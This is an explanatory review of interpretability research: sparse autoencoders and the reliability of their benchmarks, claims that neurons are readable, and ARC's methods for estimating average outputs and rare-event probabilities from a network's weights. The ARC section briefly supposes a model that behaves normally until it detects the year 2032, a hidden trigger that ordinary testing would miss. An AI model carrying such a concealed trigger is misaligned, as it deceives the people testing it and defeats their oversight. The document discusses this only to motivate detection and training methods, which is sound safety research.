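Unlike the sparse transformer, an ordinary language model comes with no list of its true parts. Its neurons looked like a poor substitute, because many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous such neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore tried to learn a better list from the activations, which turned "what does the network represent?" into an optimisation problem with a clear score. Several studies from 2026 found that this score is only weakly linked to the features themselves. Late that year, researchers at Goodfire, an AI start-up, argued that the neurons had been a good list after all.

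### Three features in two dimensions

The standard explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used tiny networks to show when superposition is worthwhile. Each network had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list.

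For example, a network might represent three features in two dimensions. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The network gives each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and applies ReLU. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

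| Features present | Dot products | After ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The network reconstructs a feature perfectly when it occurs alone, because ReLU removes the interference, so errors arise only when features occur together. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and drop the third, with an error of 1 whenever the third is present. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, the average error is p for dropping one feature and 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for overlapping all three. Overlapping, or superposition, is therefore better when features are rare. At p = 0.1, it has an average error of 0.0165, compared with 0.1 for dropping a feature. At p = 0.5, dropping a feature is slightly better, with an average error of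 0.5 compared with 0.5625.

Suppose the two dimensions are neurons, and the first feature points along the first neuron's axis. That neuron's activation is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, so no single concept describes it. A researcher who recovered the three directions could explain the activations much more clearly. The toy model shows that superposition can be useful, but it can't show how much large language models rely on it.

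### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, x̂. An entry in the list is called a latent, which keeps it distinct from a feature that the network really represents. In the standard version,

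z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b. The number of latents, m, is often at least 32 times the number of dimensions. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active.

Two numbers summarise the result. L0 is the average number of active latents per activation. Explained variance is 1 minus the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average activation. An explained variance of 0.7 means the SAE's squared error is 30 per cent of that baseline. More active latents usually allow a better reconstruction, so a fair comparison holds L0 constant.

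Nobody has to know what a latent means to calculate either number. This makes comparisons cheap, and researchers soon had many designs to compare.

| Design | How it keeps most latents at zero |
|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises the sum of the latents |
| TopK | Keeps only the k largest latents for each activation |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so some activations get more than others |
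| JumpReLU | Learns a separate threshold for each latent |
| Matryoshka | Also requires small groups of latents to rebuild the activation on their own |
| Matching pursuit | Picks latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over |

Clear measurements have helped researchers fix some faults, such as dead latents, which never activate. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on models of language, images and biology. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72 per cent did on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

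The cause is already present before training starts. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with an encoder weight of 0.01 on that coordinate starts with an input of about 10 and is active on everything. A latent with a weight of −0.01 starts at about −10 and is never active. It then gets no gradient, so its own encoder weights can't improve. Simon and colleagues measured the severity as γ, the size of the average activation relative to its variation, and derived a formula for the share of latents that ReLU silences at the start:

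share = Φ(−C/γ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 samples. At γ = 1 the share of dead latents is almost zero. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is about 39 per cent. In TopK SAEs, additional latents die because they never rank among the k largest. Subtracting the average activation beforehand reduced the share of latents dead at the start on AlphaFold3 from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent. On ESM3, another protein model, an SAE trained this way also recovered more biological concepts than one trained without the subtraction that had four times as many latents.

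Reconstruction scores are harder to interpret than a count of dead latents. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a language model continues from the reconstruction instead of the real activation, its predictions usually become as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He suggested that people had missed this partly because papers reported the increase in loss (prediction error) on a linear scale, although going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0.

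In the same discussion, another researcher objected to comparisons with zero ablation. For example, if a model's loss were 2 normally, 2.5 with the SAE and 12 with the layer set to zero, the SAE would "recover" 95 per cent of the loss. That figure would be high mostly because the model does so badly without the layer.

### How a better score can give a worse dictionary

An SAE that rebuilt every activation perfectly might still have the wrong latents, because the sparsity penalty favours combining features that occur together.

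If a model represents "dog" and "golden retriever" as orthogonal unit vectors, text about a golden retriever activates both, since every golden retriever is a dog. An SAE with one latent for each direction then needs both latents active, each with a value of 1, so L0 is 2 and the penalty is 2λ.

A second SAE keeps the "dog" latent but points the other one along the diagonal between the two directions. It can rebuild the golden retriever activation from the diagonal latent alone, with a value of √2. The reconstruction is just as good, but L0 falls to 1 and the penalty to about 1.41λ, so the second SAE is better by both of the usual measures.

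But its "dog" latent is now active for every breed except golden retrievers. This is feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific one activates instead. A researcher who looked at examples where the "dog" latent is active would label it "dog" and find no mistakes, but a filter that relied on it would miss every text about golden retrievers.

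Matryoshka SAEs penalize this solution by adding up the reconstruction errors of nested groups of latents, such as the first 100, the first 1,000 and all of them. If "dog" is in the smallest group and the diagonal latent is not, that group can rebuild part of a golden retriever activation only by using "dog". But requiring the smaller groups to reconstruct activations with fewer latents tends to make the full reconstruction worse. A researcher who chose designs by explained variance would therefore tend to reject Matryoshka SAEs.

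### Tests of what a dictionary is good for

Board games offered one way to get an independent answer key. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs on language models trained on written records of chess and Othello games. The moves determine the position, so a program can work out thousands of facts such as "there is a knight on f3". The researchers checked whether individual latents tracked these facts and whether the whole board could be reconstructed from latents that were rarely wrong. As with Casper's secret programs, though, the answer key describes the task, not how the network represents it. If a model represents squares as "mine" and "yours", its SAE could score poorly for lacking a latent for "white".

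SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) collects tests for ordinary language models. Chanin calls it the de facto standard in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Besides reconstruction, SAEBench's main tests cover three questions.

The first question is whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on one or more latents to recognise a concept such as the language of a text or someone's profession. The original version has five datasets. A later addition, sae-probes, has 113 datasets and a more careful procedure for fitting the classifiers.

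Other tests check whether changing the latents for a concept affects only that concept. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, trained for example on data in which all the doctors are men. It then ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the latents for one profession and compares the damage to that profession's classifier with the damage to the others. SAEBench also includes a version of RAVEL, which tests whether one fact about a city can be changed without changing other facts about it.

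Automated interpretability tests whether a person could label the latents. One language model describes a latent from examples, and a second uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in new text. SAEBench also has a separate test for absorption.

Most of these tests compare one SAE with another. AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) compares SAEs with other kinds of methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. SAEs were not competitive at either. Asking the model in a prompt worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods used the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

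Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025 for detecting harmful intent in users' messages. An ordinary linear classifier on the activations was almost perfect on kinds of messages absent from the training data, while classifiers restricted to SAE latents did clearly worse. Training an SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

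An SAE with all the right features might still lose these comparisons to a classifier trained on labelled examples of one concept. The classifier can use everything in the activation that predicts the label, including features unrelated to how the model uses the concept. This advantage is a less likely explanation for the neurons' lead over SAE latents on MIB's variable track, because the same procedure selected both.

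### Made-up activations with known features

Researchers can grade a dictionary directly if they construct the activations themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. This setup follows the simplest form of the superposition hypothesis. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents, one for each direction, and set L0 to the true value of 20.

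When all the features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

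In a second version, some features were thousands of times as common as others, which is closer to real activations. All four designs now had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the others recovered between 7 and 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones. One SAE can therefore find five times as many true features as another with about the same explained variance. This can happen because there are an enormous number of ways to combine 20 of the 3,200 directions, and many of these combinations add up to roughly the right activation even though no individual direction is correct.

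Real features are also unlikely to be independent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger artificial dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of them form 128 trees, in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Siblings are never active together, some features tend to occur together, and a few are much more common than the rest. The standard test uses SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a real language model probably has fewer latents than the model has features.

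The benchmark scores the dictionary in two main ways. One finds the best pairing of latents with true features and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. The other measures whether each latent is active at the right times, using F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. An absorbed "dog" latent gets a lower F1 because it doesn't activate on golden retrievers.

Matryoshka SAEs came first on both scores, despite a poor explained variance. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations well but recovered the true features poorly, because choosing latents one at a time let them use accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction without learning those features. No design was close to perfect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real model.

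Matryoshka was among the worst designs on one artificial dataset and the best on another. *SynthSAEBench* did not test plain TopK, and the two studies measure recovery differently, which may explain part of the difference. But Matryoshka SAEs are designed for hierarchical features, and the simpler dataset has none. The ranking depends on how researchers assume features are organised, and in real language models that organisation is one of the things they hope to discover.

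### Random directions do nearly as well

The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs against baselines instead. They trained the baseline SAEs in the usual way but froze or constrained part of each one. The first baseline fixes the decoder's directions at random values, so they can match the model's features only by chance. The second fixes the encoder, which determines the contexts that activate each latent. The third, called soft-frozen, lets each decoder direction move only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. If the tests detect whether an SAE has learned the right features, a fully trained SAE should easily beat all three.

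Korznikov and colleagues ran their main experiments on a middle layer of Gemma-2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of training text. They summarise their results as follows:

| Test | Baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

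An interpretability score of 0.87 does not by itself show that a direction is a unit of the model's computation, though a paper that reported only that score would look like a success. The descriptions may well be accurate, because even an arbitrary direction tends to be most active on some recognisable kind of text.

The baselines are only partly random. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns when to use each direction. A soft-frozen direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in a space this large have a similarity close to 0. So some of these latents could have learned something about the model's features. The experiment doesn't establish how much an ordinary SAE learns, but it does show that high scores on the four tests are not good evidence of a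 meaningful dictionary, since SAEs with large parts of their learning disabled also score highly.

### Testing the tests

Even a small lead could matter if the tests measured it reliably. Chanin, who also worked on *SynthSAEBench*, checked whether they do in his audit of six SAEBench tests. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the runs was noise. From the spread, he calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to distinguish them with 95 per cent confidence.

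| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, Cause score | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

If the noise is similar for other SAEs, the trained SAEs' 0.03 lead over the random baselines in automated interpretability is probably real, though small. For TPP with 50 latents, one SAE would have to score almost twice the average to be reliably better.

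Chanin then scored SAEs throughout training. With 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. SCR also fell at its usual setting of 10 latents for two of the four SAEs. When he compared very different SAEs, the tests broadly agreed on the ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. But researchers usually want to compare small variations on one design, so he also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each. The average correlation was only 0.08, and on several tests each seed produced a different winner. Only seven of 34 measures could tell the versions apart better than chance. Four were measures of reconstruction, two were settings of sae-probes, and the last was RAVEL's combined score for changing one attribute while preserving the others.

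A test can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also compared scores with the ground truth on *SynthSAEBench*. He trained 35 SAEs, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and wrote artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. For example, a probing task might be to detect whether a particular true feature is active, or whether two features are active together.

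He added controls whose quality was known in advance. Three were deliberately spoiled SAEs, two with random weights and one with its decoder directions shuffled. Another was a perfect oracle, whose latents had exactly the true directions and were active at exactly the right times. A valid test should give the oracle a high score and the spoiled SAEs low ones, except on tasks about features outside the dictionary, where even the oracle should have no special advantage. SCR failed the comparison with the SAEs' true quality when it ablated many latents, because its scores fell as that quality rose.

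Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs. The sae-probes test performed best, which he attributes to its 113 datasets and better-fitted classifiers. Ordinary sparse probing and automated interpretability have low enough noise to detect large differences between SAEs, but neither could distinguish the similar Matryoshka SAEs. Automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so he could not check either against the artificial ground truth. Reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly than any other measure, but its connection to true features is the most doubtful.

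### Were the neurons readable all along?

SAEs are necessary only if the network's own units are unreadable. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the original evidence that they are. He had helped find the best-known example of superposition, a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The accepted explanation was that later neurons could combine the pieces to recover the car feature, but Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he also argues that a neuron known for responding to both cars and cats detects a V shape common to both.

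One researcher found almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret when he first studied them. After he retrained the model with later architectural improvements, but with the same size and data, 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, so one car neuron in a small network covered what several did in a large one. Superposition would instead predict that a smaller network packs unrelated concepts together.

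For language models, the evidence is less direct. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI judged about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but it used cruder tools and studied a different model.

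Whether a neuron has one job or several depends partly on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He regards this as one concept that branched out, but a researcher who saw only the final examples might count two unrelated concepts. Weak activations make the jobs harder to count because they often reflect looser associations, and he warns that the percentages change with the threshold for ignoring them.

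The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and uses a router to choose a few of them for each token (a word or word fragment). When the researchers ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' neuron activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced what caused the remaining activations and which later neurons used them. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though some did have several. One Colorado neuron, for instance, has a rare second role for tornadoes.

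Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether the description could predict its behaviour. A judge model given only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since random text is seldom about the neuron's topic. A harder test was to simulate the neuron's activation token by token from the description and put the simulated values into the model. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73 per cent of the ablation damage that could be repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

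Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1 8B, for example, is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of a Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and Saint John. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons generally did better than keyword search at detecting harmful text but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE latents had.

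### How far the evidence for neurons goes

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity result comes from one mixture-of-experts model, a type that may be especially easy to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back*, a study of twelve models, found that units in mixture-of-experts models tend to respond to one concept at a time, and that this tendency is stronger when the model uses fewer experts at once. Cammarata reports that conventional models, such as Qwen3-32B, look roughly similar.

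inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. The question was how many neurons a model has to keep on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. For the Goodfire model itself, the share was 12 per cent when the test also covered an expert that is always switched on and ranked all the neurons together.

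These figures complicate the sparsity claim more than the claim that neurons are meaningful. A person could in principle understand each of 286,000 active neurons and still not know what the model was doing with them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also traced much of the neurons' apparent selectivity to the router, because an expert that receives only one kind of token will have neurons that respond only to that kind. A test of Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate was planned but had not appeared by the end of November.

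*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a more basic objection, about the text used for these measurements. It points out that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a description that works on ordinary documents might fail. The post suggests testing neurons on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, on strange tokens known to make models malfunction, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a baseline test of whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt would.

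The objection has some merit because Goodfire's evidence is best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their effect in roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of their range, and that the neurons' descriptions are more precise there. If an unusual prompt made the model depend on a rare role or on many weak activations together, the usual description would be incomplete. Nobody has yet shown that this happens often.

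Other researchers also doubt that the change is as large as the essay suggests. According to the news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. Cammarata himself accepts that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

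### What would be left of the feature problem

If most MLP neurons are readable, the SAE problem for MLPs wrongly assumes that there is a hidden dictionary to recover. A perfect reconstruction score would mean only that a second network had learned to imitate one that was already readable. The problem would instead be to describe a given neuron, and a natural score would be how well the description predicts the neuron's activations on unseen text, including unusual text. Researchers could still disagree about whether two roles count as one concept, but this would matter less if the description predicted both.

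The residual stream is a separate case, because its coordinates are not neurons and all the components share it. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that something like superposition probably occurs there, because the need for compression is much greater. She doubts that it also occurs among MLP neurons, since interference in both places would create too much noise. She also notes that a method for decomposing the weights finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more under superposition. If she is right, the toy model was a reasonable description of one part of a transformer, and there are still features for an SAE to find in the residual stream.

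Readable neurons would also not solve the circuit problem. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits, for instance, varied greatly between examples of the same task. Knowing what every neuron does would therefore not explain why the model uses such different neurons for similar examples.

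## Can a network's weights predict its average output better than sampling?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges an explanation of a network by how accurately an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's average output with a given amount of computation. Unlike circuit diagrams, variable locations and neuron descriptions, the explanation doesn't have to be something people can read. The baseline is to run the network on random inputs and average the outputs. In 2026 ARC beat this baseline on wide networks with random weights, but it has no comparable result yet for trained networks, which are the ones people want to understand.

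### Two averages that structure makes cheap

Suppose a single neuron receives a random number Z from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and outputs ReLU(Z). Its average output has an exact formula:

E[ReLU(Z)] = ∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

The neuron's outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.584, so the average of 10,000 samples has a standard error of 0.584/√10,000, or about 0.006. Making that error ten times smaller would take a hundred times as many samples.

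Knowing the structure helps even more with rare events. ARC gives the example of a detector that labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each holds one time in a million and the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who saw only the detector's labels would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate this. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability from about a million samples, three million in all, and multiply the results. The answer would be rough, since a million samples contain only about one case of each condition. It also assumes independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

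ARC is interested in this problem because a model could be dangerous only in very rare circumstances. In the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests would never show the bad behaviour, but its cause would be somewhere in the weights. If developers could estimate the behaviour's probability from the weights, they could also train the model to reduce that probability without ever seeing the behaviour.

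### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Roughly, every network has a short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of compute. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Loosely, it must deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones.

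For example, suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a crude argument gives an initial estimate of 0 for its average output. The network is then run on 100 different inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic algorithm would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, because nothing has yet shown that the other inputs behave the same way. If the network does always output 1, the explanation has to show why.

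In the full statement, a network M with parameters θ takes a context c and a random input x. For every architecture, there should be an estimator G such that every θ has an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ itself, with which G meets three conditions at any tolerance ε:

- G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output over x.
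- G is mechanistic.

The error bound equals the expected error from averaging the outputs of 1/ε² sampled runs. ARC's first version had no context, so π could satisfy the conditions by simply containing the average output. Adding a context prevents this because G must then output the answer to a randomly chosen question about the network, and π is too short to contain the answers to all of them.

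ARC also calls π "advice", and how much of it G needs depends on where the weights come from. In the average-case form of the principle, the weights are random and count as part of the context, so G needs no advice because a random network has no special structure to point out. The worst-case form covers every possible θ, including weights that someone chose to make the estimate wrong, so G needs the advice.

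Even if good advice always exists, it might be impossible to find. ARC therefore has a third version, "train and explain", in which a second algorithm follows the training run and builds the explanation as it goes, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. ARC would consider doubling the cost of training well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

The principle requires the estimator only to match sampling, because some facts about a network are effectively random. ARC's example is a circuit that takes 100 input bits but uses only the first ten, and happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. If advice tells the estimator that only ten bits matter, it can run all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer, while a sampler needs about 10,000 runs to tell 49 per cent from 50. With time for only 512 runs, the estimator has to check half the cases and assume that the rest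 split evenly. Its typical error is then about half the sampler's, a modest gain. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks because they have much more structure.

### Following a distribution through a network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) solves an average-case version of the problem. The networks are MLPs with n inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons each, and n outputs. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and estimates the average of each output when the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The score is the mean squared error for a given number of arithmetic operations.

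Their method, cumulant propagation, keeps a summary of how the activations are distributed and updates it layer by layer. Cumulants are the numbers in this summary. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For two activations X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

so the covariance is the correction to what independence would give. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from one.

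The researchers choose a maximum order, K, and the algorithm does the following:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. The means are 0, the variances are 1 and everything else is 0.
2. At each weight matrix W, it updates the cumulants with exact formulas. The means μ become Wμ, for example, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. At each activation function, it has to approximate. It replaces the function with a Hermite expansion, a sum of polynomials suited to a normal distribution with that neuron's estimated mean and variance, and drops the less important terms.
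4. At the output, it returns the estimated means.

The average output can be estimated without running any inputs through the network by assuming that the input to each ReLU is normal. A network small enough to solve by hand shows how this assumption causes error. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal inputs, let the hidden neurons be h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and let the output be ReLU(h₁ − h₂). Each hidden neuron has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so h₁ − h₂ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If this difference were normal, the average output would be 0.399 × √0.682, or about 0.329.

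The true average is 1/(2√π), or about 0.282. The estimate is too high because the difference is far from normally distributed; it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative. The third-order cumulant is 0 by symmetry, and the first correction from the fourth-order cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313. The uncorrected estimate is about as accurate as averaging 120 random inputs, which would be a poor result on a larger network.

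The method works much better on wide networks, where each neuron sums contributions from hundreds of others. This makes its input close to normally distributed, so the cumulants that the algorithm ignores are small.

The covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so the terms that the algorithm drops for such pairs shrink as the network gets wider. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle terms that involve the same neuron more than once, by also expanding powers of the activation function. When K is odd, they also track one extra number from the next order up. When they removed both adjustments, the error no longer fell with width. According to Hilton's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), ARC had published the general method in 2022 but discovered details like these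 only after it set out to beat sampling.

### The theorem and the measurements

One run of the network takes about n² operations per layer, and reaching a mean squared error of ε² by sampling takes about 1/ε² runs. For a fixed number of layers, sampling therefore takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches the same error in time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster. Most of this gain comes from storing the cumulants compactly. For K of 3 or more, the cumulants of order K normally take nᴷ numbers to store, but a factorised form needs only about nᴷ⁻¹.

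With n = 256 and ε = 1/256, the two formulas give about 4.3 billion operations for sampling and 17 million for the algorithm, before constant factors. The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- The target ε² is at most of order 1/n², though not smaller than every power of 1/n. For less demanding targets, the proof shows only that the algorithm matches sampling.
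- The activation functions are polynomials, which ReLU is not. The team expects that the proof can be extended.
- The error is an average over random weights, so an unlucky network could do worse.

The experiments used ReLU anyway. The team ran about 17 billion samples through each network to find the true averages. A gain of 100 in the table means sampling needs 100 times as many operations to reach the same mean squared error.

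| Hidden layers, at width 256 | Gain over sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 |
| 4 | About 10 to 100, and in some cases more than 100 |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo, a form of sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly, gained at most a factor of about 10.

The method's main weakness is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, which grows with the number of layers L, while a sampler's error does not. The algorithms did badly on narrow, deep networks, and tracking more cumulants could make them worse. The method also compares better with sampling on operation counts than on running time. Hilton notes that it often takes longer to run than sampling, because the team made no serious attempt to optimise it for the hardware.

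Because the score is clear, outsiders can compete on it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has launched a public contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

### Events too rare to sample

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. They used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as much compute as 5,695 samples.

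Drawing N samples is useless for estimating probabilities below about 1/N. If the true probability is 1/(100N), the typical error is ten times the probability itself, so a guess of zero would be more accurate. At that probability, about 2 in a million in this experiment, the algorithm's error was less than 30 per cent of the true value. The algorithm was more accurate than every other method the team tried, down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

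The results on language models were less favourable. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Hilton, 2025) compared two approaches on small transformers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely. Activation extrapolation, which is closer to ARC's ideas, fits a probability distribution to values inside the model and extrapolates to its tail. Importance sampling performed better, although activation extrapolation still beat ordinary sampling. ARC then turned to simpler networks.

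A good estimate of a rare event's probability could also help train a model to avoid that event. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using sampled inputs, so if a dangerous event never occurs in the samples, the model gets no training against it. ARC's estimates are differentiable, so training can reduce the estimated probability directly. So far, Wu and colleagues have only used this to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the student's weights become less random.

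### Random products and a stronger conjecture

ARC has also looked for average-case problems beyond MLPs. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average of a product of many random factors. One example is the share of true/false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. Each clause is a factor equal to 1 if the assignment satisfies it and 0 if not, so the product is 1 only when every clause holds. A second example is the probability that all the neurons in a random one-layer network are active at once.

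Multiplying out the product exactly would usually take far too long, so the algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step. It uses the distribution of the remaining factors to keep the information most likely to affect the final average. On both of these problems, it roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. On random permanents, a matrix quantity similar to the determinant, it falls further short of sampling.

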